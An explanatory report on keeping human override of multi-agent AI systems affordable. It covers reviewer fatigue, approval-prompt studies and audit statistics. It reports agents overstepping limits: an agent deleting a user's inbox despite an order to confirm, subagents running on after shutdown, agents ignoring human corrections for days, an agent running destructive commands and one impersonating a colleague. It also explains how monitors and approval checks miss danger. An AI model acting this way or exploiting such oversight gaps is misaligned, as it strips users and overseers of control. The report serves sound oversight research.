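# Keeping Human Override Affordable in Systems Run by AI Agents

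## What a person needs in order to override a group of AI agents

Human override is a person's ability to stop, reverse or change what an automated system is doing. Override is fairly simple for factory machines and trains, which have had emergency stops for generations, because one operator watches one machine and can see when it goes wrong. It is harder with AI agents because one person may be responsible for many agents that act on one another's work and produce far more activity than she can read.

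An agent is an AI model placed in software that lets it plan, act with tools, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a chatbot that returns one answer to one question. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions or outputs affect one another, whether they exchange messages or only share a folder.

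*MS-Eval* (2026) reports that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all let a main agent, or orchestrator, split a task into parts and hand them to subagents. A subagent is a separate session that starts for one task and works only from the instructions and files it receives. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project that used agents to write machine-checkable mathematics, gave parallel subagents separate files so that their edits would not conflict. No software enforced this convention.

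The person in charge often does not choose how many agents run. In the main setup of *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), the orchestrator could run up to 20 subagents at once, and the prompt let it decide how many to use. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran three commercial coding agents on 354 tasks and found that the orchestrators created more subagents for harder tasks. In one run, 20 subagents started within 11 seconds.

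*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger job. Sumner, who created Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, used Claude agents to move about 535,000 lines of it from one programming language to another. The work took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, and at one stage 64 agents were running at once, in four groups of 16. The project produced 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes), including 695 in the busiest hour, or about one every five seconds. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading outputs by hand and changing the workflows when he found a fault. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so his account is not neutral, but the ratio of one engineer to 64 agents is clear.

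Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connect agents to one another by design, with coding as the main exception. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes how a person's job shifts from commanding agents to supervising them as their number grows. She may be able to follow one agent in detail, but with hundreds she has to choose which ones to look at.

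### Oversight and override

Oversight is everything people do to learn what agents are doing and to judge it. Override is a human act that stops, reverses or changes what agents are doing. For example, if a bookkeeper reads through the payments her firm's agents have prepared, she is exercising oversight, and if she cancels one, she is overriding the agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts override as one part of oversight. It is still useful to distinguish the two, because a firm can have excellent records but no way to stop its agents, or be able to stop them without anyone knowing when to do so.

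A person's oversight is effective if it changes the outcome when the agents are wrong; otherwise it is nominal. Suppose the bookkeeper must approve every payment but sees only a name and an amount. She will approve a payment to a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, so her oversight is nominal. If she can also see the delivery record and hold the payment, she can catch the mistake, and her oversight is effective. The two arrangements look the same when there are no mistakes, which is one reason nominal oversight persists.

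In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe pause buttons, approval prompts and progress reports as oversight in name only when the user lacks the conditions to act on them. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can interpret outputs, intervene and override, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that such frameworks offer little on whether a person can realistically do this at each decision.

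### The steps of an override

An override is a chain of separate events, and it succeeds only if all of them happen before the harm becomes permanent:

1. Someone notices that something may be wrong.
2. She understands it well enough to know what to stop.
3. She decides to act.
4. She has the authority to act, or finds someone who has it.
5. She issues the order.
6. The order reaches every affected agent and takes effect there.
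7. Someone repairs the damage already done.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, given that the steps before it succeeded. All seven then succeed about 70 percent of the time (0.95⁷), so about three in ten overrides fail even though each step looks reliable. If any one step has no chance of success, the override always fails, however reliable the other six are. Improving a good step therefore helps little while a bad one remains.

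*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also uses an all-or-nothing definition, under which oversight is effective if and only if the person has epistemic access (she can know what she needs to know), self-control, intentions that fit the role, and causal power over the system. Epistemic access roughly covers noticing and understanding, self-control and intentions affect the decision, and causal power covers the rest. The level required varies with the setting, so a person well equipped to oversee one system may be badly equipped to oversee another.

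People struggle to notice and understand what a group of agents is doing mostly because there is so much to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents, was asked which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read. Even a complete log may leave out what the reader most needs to know, such as why the system changed strategy halfway through.

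A person can make the wrong decision even with the facts on the screen. The drawbacks of stopping work are immediate and visible, while the harm is still only a possibility, and a person who has answered many requests may have stopped checking them closely (approval fatigue). The person also needs the authority to intervene, which is for the organisation to settle. Passi and Singh want deployers (the organisations that put agents to work) to name in advance who may halt a process, revoke an agent's credentials or demand that it run again. Reid and colleagues warn that a reviewer may be able to approve actions but not stop the agent, pause the workflow or roll back what the agent has done.

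In February 2026, an attempt to override an AI agent failed because of the override channel, the technical and organisational means by which an override takes effect. Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox. She noticed at once, understood what was happening, and had the right to stop it because the inbox was hers. But she could not stop it from her phone, as she wrote in a post that PC Gamer reprinted, and had to run to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that nothing had worked until she "killed all the processes on the host". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written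 summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

When there are several agents instead of one on a single machine, an order can work on some and miss others. Reid and colleagues describe subagents that go on running, unseen, after someone shuts down the orchestrator that started them. Foster also notes that an agent may start child agents that keep running after it stops.

Agents can also receive an order and carry on as before. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025, and another agent then created an empty file with a matching name. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The agents gave more weight to the file and their stored notes than to the corrections in the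 chat, until a person stepped in and ended the search.

Whether a person can repair the damage depends on what the agents did before they stopped. Foster suggests that agents should need a stronger justification for irreversible actions than for reversible ones. About two minutes into the full run of Sumner's project, one agent set its uncommitted changes aside, another brought changes back, and then an agent ran a command that erases uncommitted changes. Sumner had the workflow rewritten to forbid those commands, and the agents resumed. The override seems to have worked because the instructions for all the agents came from one place and because, luckily, there was little to lose so early in the run.

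### Before, during and after the work

People can oversee agents by steering them before they start, monitoring them while they run, or auditing their work afterwards. Passi and Singh studied all three in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do routine analysis of fruit fly movement on video in a way that scientists would accept.

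Steering means setting an agent's permissions, budget and instructions in advance. The laboratory team argued about how much to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the form of the output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions, and the project's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into what was meant to be a test. Anyone who delegates work faces the same dilemma. If the instructions are sparse, the agent has to fill in the method and may choose wrongly. Full instructions require the person to foresee every important detail, and by then she has done much of the work herself. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse on the minimal prompt but used more computation on the maximal one.

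The monitoring example was a task in which the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked only a few signals that would reveal a broken analysis: the left and right legs of a walking fly should alternate, and a leg moving faster than a set speed should count as swinging. These are good cues, but they can miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible. A monitor who has time for only a few cues will miss any error that leaves them unchanged. The team did not watch its agents live, so the example is useful for deciding what to look at but provides little evidence about whether anyone could react in time.

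An audit examines a selection of the agents' past actions. In one task, an agent had to find the average speed of a group of flies with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The team found the fault only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its result. Auditing outputs takes little effort but would have missed this fault, and auditing how the agent reached them is slow, for the reasons shown in the Magentic-One log. Both kinds of audit happen after the agent has acted, so if it has made a payment or deleted something, an audit can only start the repair.

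The fieldwork covers a handful of episodes in one laboratory and gives no error rates, so it is good evidence of how each kind of oversight can fail, but not of how often. If anything, the setting made oversight easier, because the researchers knew what a correct method looked like and had time to check for it.

### Affordable, and for whom

An override is affordable when the cost of keeping it and using it is below the loss it prevents. For a given period this can be written as

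$$K + U < L_0 - L_1$$

where $K$ is the cost of keeping the override ready (reviewers' time, records, backups, drills), $U$ is the cost of using it (halted work, including the times when the alarm was false), $L_0$ is the expected loss without it and $L_1$ the expected loss with it. Purely nominal oversight leaves the loss where it was, so $L_1$ equals $L_0$ and the right-hand side is zero. By this definition it is never affordable, however little it costs.

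How much a deployer should spend on controlling the same agents can depend on where they are used. Reid and colleagues make the standard risk-management point that a deployer may accept a higher failure rate where the possible harm is minor, but should pay for more and stronger controls where it is severe.

The deployer usually pays $K$ and $U$, and by default it counts only its own losses, although customers and strangers bear others. Reid and colleagues describe personal data leaking in small amounts from many organisations' agents. Other agents may combine the pieces into a wider loss of privacy that no single deployer is placed to see. Employees can also lose when a firm names one of them as the person in charge and she takes the blame for a failure she had no means to prevent. An override may therefore be well worth its cost when everyone's losses are counted, but still look too expensive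 to the deployer, who decides whether to have it.

### Forty agents and two reviewers

In a hypothetical company, 40 agents each take 50 consequential actions a day, such as making a payment, changing a customer's record or writing to someone outside the firm. Four of these 2,000 daily actions are harmful, but nobody knows in advance which four. A proper review of one action takes two minutes, and the company has two reviewers, who can each work attentively for six hours a day.

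Together the two reviewers have 720 minutes, enough for 360 reviews. This review capacity covers 18 percent of the day's actions and leaves the other 1,640 unread. Reading everything would take 4,000 minutes, or nearly 67 hours, and require at least 12 reviewers. These proportions are plausible. Sumner's project averaged about 590 commits a day with one engineer overseeing them, while a single reviewer at the rate assumed here would get through 180. Even that rate is optimistic, since it allows only two minutes to check each commit.

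The 18 percent is an upper limit on the noticing step alone. It assumes that both reviewers stay attentive for the full six hours and that an order to stop would work. The percentage also falls with each agent the company adds. A forty-first agent would add 50 actions a day, and reviewing them all would take 100 minutes, more than a quarter of one reviewer's attentive time.

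## How much review a person can do before scrutiny fails

The forty-agent company gets its 360 reviews a day only if both reviewers read the last action as carefully as the first. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people rarely manage this, because attention drifts during a long watch. People also overlook things that turn up rarely, defer to a machine that is usually right and, over the years, lose the skill to do the work themselves. These problems need different remedies, since a rest break may restore a tired reviewer's attention but won't give her the skill to understand code she could not have written.

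### Why people miss things

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes Norman Mackworth's laboratory version of the job. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and pressed a key whenever it made an occasional double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. The signals were as clear at the end as at the beginning, so the decline came from the watching itself, and most of it came early. Someone who monitors a feed of agent activity probably needs to hand over long before six hours.

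People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, apparently because long runs of empty images led them to give up sooner. Harmful actions by agents are usually rarer still. As agents improve, reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, though fewer errors get through in total. In 1,000 images, missing 7 percent of 500 tools leaves 35 undetected, while missing 30 percent of ten tools leaves three.

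Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested deference to machines in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right about when to respond. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it noticed the event about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students who had it took that action about 65 percent of the time, although accurate gauges contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it can affect a reviewer on her first request, before she is tired. Language models may make it worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a chatbot's fluent style as a sign of accuracy.

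Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues, from analysis rather than experiment, that automating industrial control rooms erodes operators' skill. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch and to take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires skill, but an operator who only watches gets no practice. The failures that reach her are also the unusual ones, so she may need more skill than she did before automation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who supervise them, although they describe the evidence as still emerging. They add that someone who learns a job with agents from the start may never acquire the skill to check the agents.

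### How many agents one person can attend to

Even a reviewer with none of these weaknesses can only help one agent at a time. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University worked out a simple estimate of how many robots one operator could handle, which they called fan-out:

$$F = \frac{T_u}{T_a} + 1$$

Here $T_u$ is the time a robot can run unattended before it needs the operator, and $T_a$ is the time she must then give it. Suppose an AI agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of a person's attention. The fan-out is 12/3 + 1, or five, because the person can help four other agents for three minutes each while the first runs alone.

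The fan-out would rise to nine if a better model could run alone for 24 minutes, or if she cut her attention to 90 seconds per agent. She could keep raising it by looking at each agent more briefly. The formula doesn't measure whether her attention did any good, so the fan-out can be high even when she oversees the agents in name only.

The estimate also assumes that the agents take turns. Five agents that each need three minutes of a person's attention in every 15 will fill all of her time. If all five stop at once because a service they share has gone down, the last one waits 12 minutes, and together they lose 30 minutes of work. Random variation also causes delays, because requests bunch up and she can't use earlier free time to shorten a later queue. With the same averages but random running and attention times, the standard queueing model has her idle about a fifth of the time, yet agents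 wait an average of nearly four minutes per request. Waiting is also safe only if the agent stops acting while it waits.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell modelled how many drones one operator could control. When they added waiting times to the model, that number fell by up to 67 percent. The largest source of delay was operators failing to realise that a drone needed them. A person supervising agents can easily make the same mistake, especially when an agent that has gone wrong looks as busy as one that has not.

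### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of how well people answer these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

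Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. The testers caught 13.6 percent and the check caught 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
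| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so adding them to the check would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers' detection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. At two minutes per action, each reviewer in the forty-agent company would reach the fiftieth request in under two hours. The testers' lower rate late in a session looks like approval fatigue, but it is hard to be sure because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic also does not explain how it chose when the command appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked faster. They had also seen 50 harmless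 requests in a row, so tiredness and the rarity of danger could both have contributed.

The testers' early performance seems more important than its later decline. They missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had much chance to get tired, so shorter shifts could at best have brought everyone back to that level.

These numbers call for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at stake might look harder. Other biases probably raised the testers' detection rate, since people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and real dangers are often less obvious than the commands in this test. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment,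 which makes the 89 percent difficult to interpret, because a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent. On a different benchmark, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that 62.7 percent of dangerous tasks still ended in harm with Claude Code's built-in check. The gap between people and the check may therefore differ in other settings. Still, even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

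### What approval rates reveal

In everyday use of Claude Code, users reject 3 percent of single permission requests but 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That may well be true, but the rate doesn't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

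The contrast with plans is better evidence that people engage with some requests more than others. The comparison is imperfect because a user can reject a harmless plan just because she prefers another approach, while she is unlikely to have strong preferences about a command that lists files. Users' settings are clearer evidence. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop prompting them about shell commands.

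Part of the problem is that approval prompts show too little. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in commercial systems display a raw command on one line. A plan or a side-by-side view of file changes (a diff) tells the user much more, but these usually come with other kinds of approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means agreeing to whatever the script contains. Even a fully alert reviewer would miss a danger in that script unless she opened the file.

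Developers who review code carefully may not be as careful when approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents write. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of that code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. This is worrying because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

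Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to arise only because heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more requests. But developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secret files.

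These are self-reports from volunteers, and the team discarded 380 of the 583 submissions as incomplete, hasty, duplicated or otherwise suspect. The percentages describe this group rather than developers in general. But people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true rates may be higher.

### Confidence in work that looks finished

Developers who give up on reading every command can still review the finished work. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and the developers talked about this kind of oversight more than any other. Before the work began, they also set limits on what an agent could do and drafted a plan with it, but they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some were strict about the result, and one read and approved every line of code for systems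 that other people depended on. But many felt distant from code they had not written, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each correction also created more to review, since the agent might have changed other things while fixing the fault.

The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan if the plan looked sensible, and that the code was right if the tests passed. They skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. In unfamiliar territory, they tended to trust the agent because they had no basis for disagreeing. One developer, who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, recalled, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That developer had read all the code but lacked the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake.

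Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given the volume of code. Their study had only 17 participants, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and it covered agents from mid-2025. Most participants were experienced and gave their agents small tasks, so oversight was probably easier for them than for most people. The interviews also cannot measure how many errors participants missed.

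In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 they got wrong, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

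In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did something beyond running the supplied tests, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 tasks, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, and recognised the defect in 30. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not. About two-thirds of the failures came from people who never tried a test aimed at a specific risk.

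Confidence predicted success poorly, and time and skill predicted it better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent and beginners 17 percent, although those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent in the next three, while their average confidence hardly changed.

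A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It does fit the older research on rare targets, and would mean that one correct task can undo much of the caution that a visible failure creates.

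Success also ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, so the overall rate is a poor guide to defects in general. Some participants admitted they tried less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. On the other hand, the agent's first attempt was faulty in four of the six tasks. Most real agents fail much less often, so their reviewers have less reason to stay suspicious.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

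If each request makes the next review a little worse, sending more actions to a person could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds this idea into a simulation. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer, which the model calls escalation. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

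$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of actions that she has already had to review and $C$ is her capacity. She is perfect until she reaches $C$. Each further request then costs her two percentage points, until 40 requests past capacity she hits a floor and catches only one dangerous action in five. With a capacity of 25, for example, she catches 60 percent at a load of 45 and 20 percent from 65 onwards.

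Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be difficult, of which 83 carried a label of needing approval or blocking. If the guard escalates too little, dangerous actions go ahead without review. If it escalates too much, the reviewer is worn out by the time many of them reach her. With a capacity of 50, escalating everything gives her 50 reviews at full reliability, 40 on the way down and 35 at the floor. Safety therefore rises with the escalation rate at first and later falls, tracing an inverted U. The simulation gives these results:

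| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything goes to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the inverted U follows from that assumption, as the paper states. In this model, a reviewer who never tired would catch every dangerous action if everything were escalated, so the best rate would be 100 percent. Turan also assumed the slope, the floor and the three capacities, and the model doesn't let the reviewer recover during breaks. The safest rates in the table are not suitable settings for real systems, particularly since two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous. The best rate could be quite different in a real stream with very few dangerous actions.

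The model's reviewer also performs better than Anthropic's testers did. At her most exhausted she still catches 20 percent of dangerous actions, while the testers caught about 17 percent early in their sessions. If the testers are at all typical of people reviewing raw commands, fatigue is a smaller problem than the difficulty of judging the commands. Sending a person fewer requests would help only if she could judge the ones that remained, which probably means giving her better information or asking her about something larger than a single command.

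Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. A detection rate therefore depends on who decides which actions are dangerous, though this result isn't evidence of how much real people would disagree.

### Finding the limit before it causes harm

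The Australian government study by Reid and colleagues uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act too quickly, and in too great a volume, for the people overseeing them to keep up. Saturation can go unnoticed for a long time because the queue keeps moving and the records show that a person approved every action. There may be no sign that the reviewer's scrutiny has failed until a harmful action arrives.

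Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load by risk level and time period, and tracking whether she stays within the limit. Useful measures include how long requests have waited, the number of approvals per hour, the time spent on each request and how often she overrides the agents. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A fan-out calculation could give a first estimate of the limit, but it would need a generous margin for requests that arrive together.

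None of those signs shows whether the reviewer would catch a real error. A fast reviewer may be careless or very good, and a low override rate may mean that the agents are working well. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend putting known errors into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewer catches. For errors taken from past work, they suggest first having people examine the cases with plenty of time, then comparing those judgments with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The difference is an estimate of how many errors reviewers miss because of their workload.

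Seeded errors may also give the reviewer a reason to keep looking, since they make targets less rare. But they take up some of the capacity they measure, and they test only for the kinds of error somebody thought to include. They also cannot replace the practice of doing the work. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people to make themselves, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the agents' decisions. A deployer that does this will pay for some work its agents could have done more cheaply, and must include that expense in the cost of keeping the override ready.

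## What an audit can and cannot show on a fixed budget

Suppose the two reviewers in the forty-agent company spend their 360 reviews on a random sample of the day's 2,000 actions. Each of the four harmful actions has an 18 percent chance of landing in the sample, so the reviewers can expect to see 0.72 of them a day. The chance that they see none is

$$\frac{1640}{2000}\times\frac{1639}{1999}\times\frac{1638}{1998}\times\frac{1637}{1997}\approx 0.45$$

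Each fraction is the chance that one more harmful action falls among the 1,640 that nobody reads, given that the previous ones did. Even reviewers who never make a mistake will therefore find none of the four harmful actions on about 45 percent of days, and all four on about one day in a thousand.

### What a clean sample proves

The reviewers do not know that there are four harmful actions, so they have to work backwards from what they find. Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut that they credit to a statistician named Hanley. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent cases are all free of it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives, when $n$ is above about 30,

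$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a sample of $n$ cases contains no failures, one can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below $3/n$, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with such injuries in as many as 0.4 percent or 12 percent of operations.

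If reviewers find no harmful actions in a sample of 360, the company can conclude that fewer than about 0.8 percent of its agents' actions are harmful. That still allows about 17 harmful actions in a typical day, four times the true number. The limit for the audited day is slightly lower, at 15, because the reviewers have already read nearly a fifth of that day's actions.

A longer record is much more informative. Five clean days make 1,800 clean reviews, which lowers the limit to one in 600, or just over three harmful actions a day. If there were four harmful actions every day, five samples in a row would be clean only about 2 percent of the time. But the company can pool the days only if its agents stay the same, so it has to restart the count after a new model or new instructions. And if harmful actions come in bursts, a clean week is weak evidence about the next one.

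The rule also leaves out what the company knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, argues for combining such knowledge with the data, and warns that choosing the upper limit out of caution can backfire in later decisions. For example, the upper limit is 10 percent for an agent with 30 clean reviews and 1 percent for one with 300. A manager who ranks agents by their upper limits will send her reviewers to the agents they have checked least, even if she has good reason to think others are more dangerous.

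### When the reviewers miss things

So far the reviewers have caught every harmful action they read. If their detection rate is $d$, each harmful action has a chance of only $0.18d$ of coming to light, and the rule of three becomes $3/(nd)$. The lowest rate in this table is the one Anthropic measured among testers answering permission prompts:

| Detection rate | Days on which the audit finds nothing | Harmful actions a day that a clean sample still allows |
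|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 17 |
| 50% | 69% | 33 |
| 13.6% | 91% | about 120 |

In the bottom row, the audit finds nothing on nine days out of ten, and a clean result is consistent with 30 times the true number of harmful actions. The calculation also depends on the reviewers' detection rate, which the company can estimate by planting known errors. Without that estimate, the company cannot use a clean audit to put a useful upper limit on the rate of harm.

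The detection rate depends partly on what reviewers read. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied the full logs of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer who read only the final answers would have missed that evidence. The typical error also occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, so a reviewer who read only the last few steps would often see the consequences but miss the cause.

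These percentages probably overstate how well log audits work. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs knowing that every one had failed. An auditor facing a mix of good and bad runs has to notice the evidence without knowing which runs failed. In the other 28 percent of runs, the log held no such evidence before the failure, so an auditor would have needed information the agents had not recorded.

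Reviewers can easily find some faults without reading the logs. Wang and colleagues ran a text search over 58 logs from one of the systems and found that 26 runs had ended when a content filter stopped the main agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A search like this can cover every run with almost no effort, which leaves reviewers more time for faults that need judgment.

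### Rare failures and expensive ones

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful. By the rule of three, it needs 30,000 clean reviews, which would take its entire review capacity for 83 days. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful actions they review, it needs 60,000 reviews and 167 days. If the sample contains one harmful action, it needs about 47,000 reviews even with perfect detection. For a limit of one in 100,000, it needs 300,000 clean reviews, which would take more than three years of working days, and few agents stay unchanged for that long.

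Even a certified rate of one harmful action in 10,000 may be too high. At 2,000 actions a day, it allows one harmful action every five days on average, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the action does. Suppose three of the company's four daily harmful actions are duplicate emails that cost $20 each to correct, and the fourth is a $30,000 payment to the wrong account. Reviewers who catch the three emails but miss the payment have found 75 percent of the harmful actions and prevented 0.2 percent of the loss.

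Reviewers can do better by starting with the actions that could cause the greatest loss. If only 50 of the 2,000 actions are payments above $10,000, they can review all of them in 100 minutes. The chance that they review the bad payment rises from 18 to 100 percent, and they have 310 reviews left for the other actions.

Only a few of an agent's actions may matter, as in one log that Wang and colleagues describe. An agent in a simulated software company was told to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A random sample of 18 percent of the actions would include at least one of those two about a third of the time. A reviewer who asked for a list of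 outside changes would have had only those two to read.

### When one review is worth its cost

The comparison that makes an override affordable also works for a single action. Reviewing it is worthwhile when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the action is harmful, $d$ the detection rate, $L$ the loss that the review could still avoid and $c$ the cost of the review. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a two-minute review costs $2. With a detection rate of 50 percent, reviewing a random action in the forty-agent company ($p$ = 0.002) pays only if the avoidable loss is above $2,000. For an action with a 5 percent chance of being harmful, the threshold falls to $80. A payment with a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong is worth reviewing if $1 million is at stake, because the expected saving is $5.

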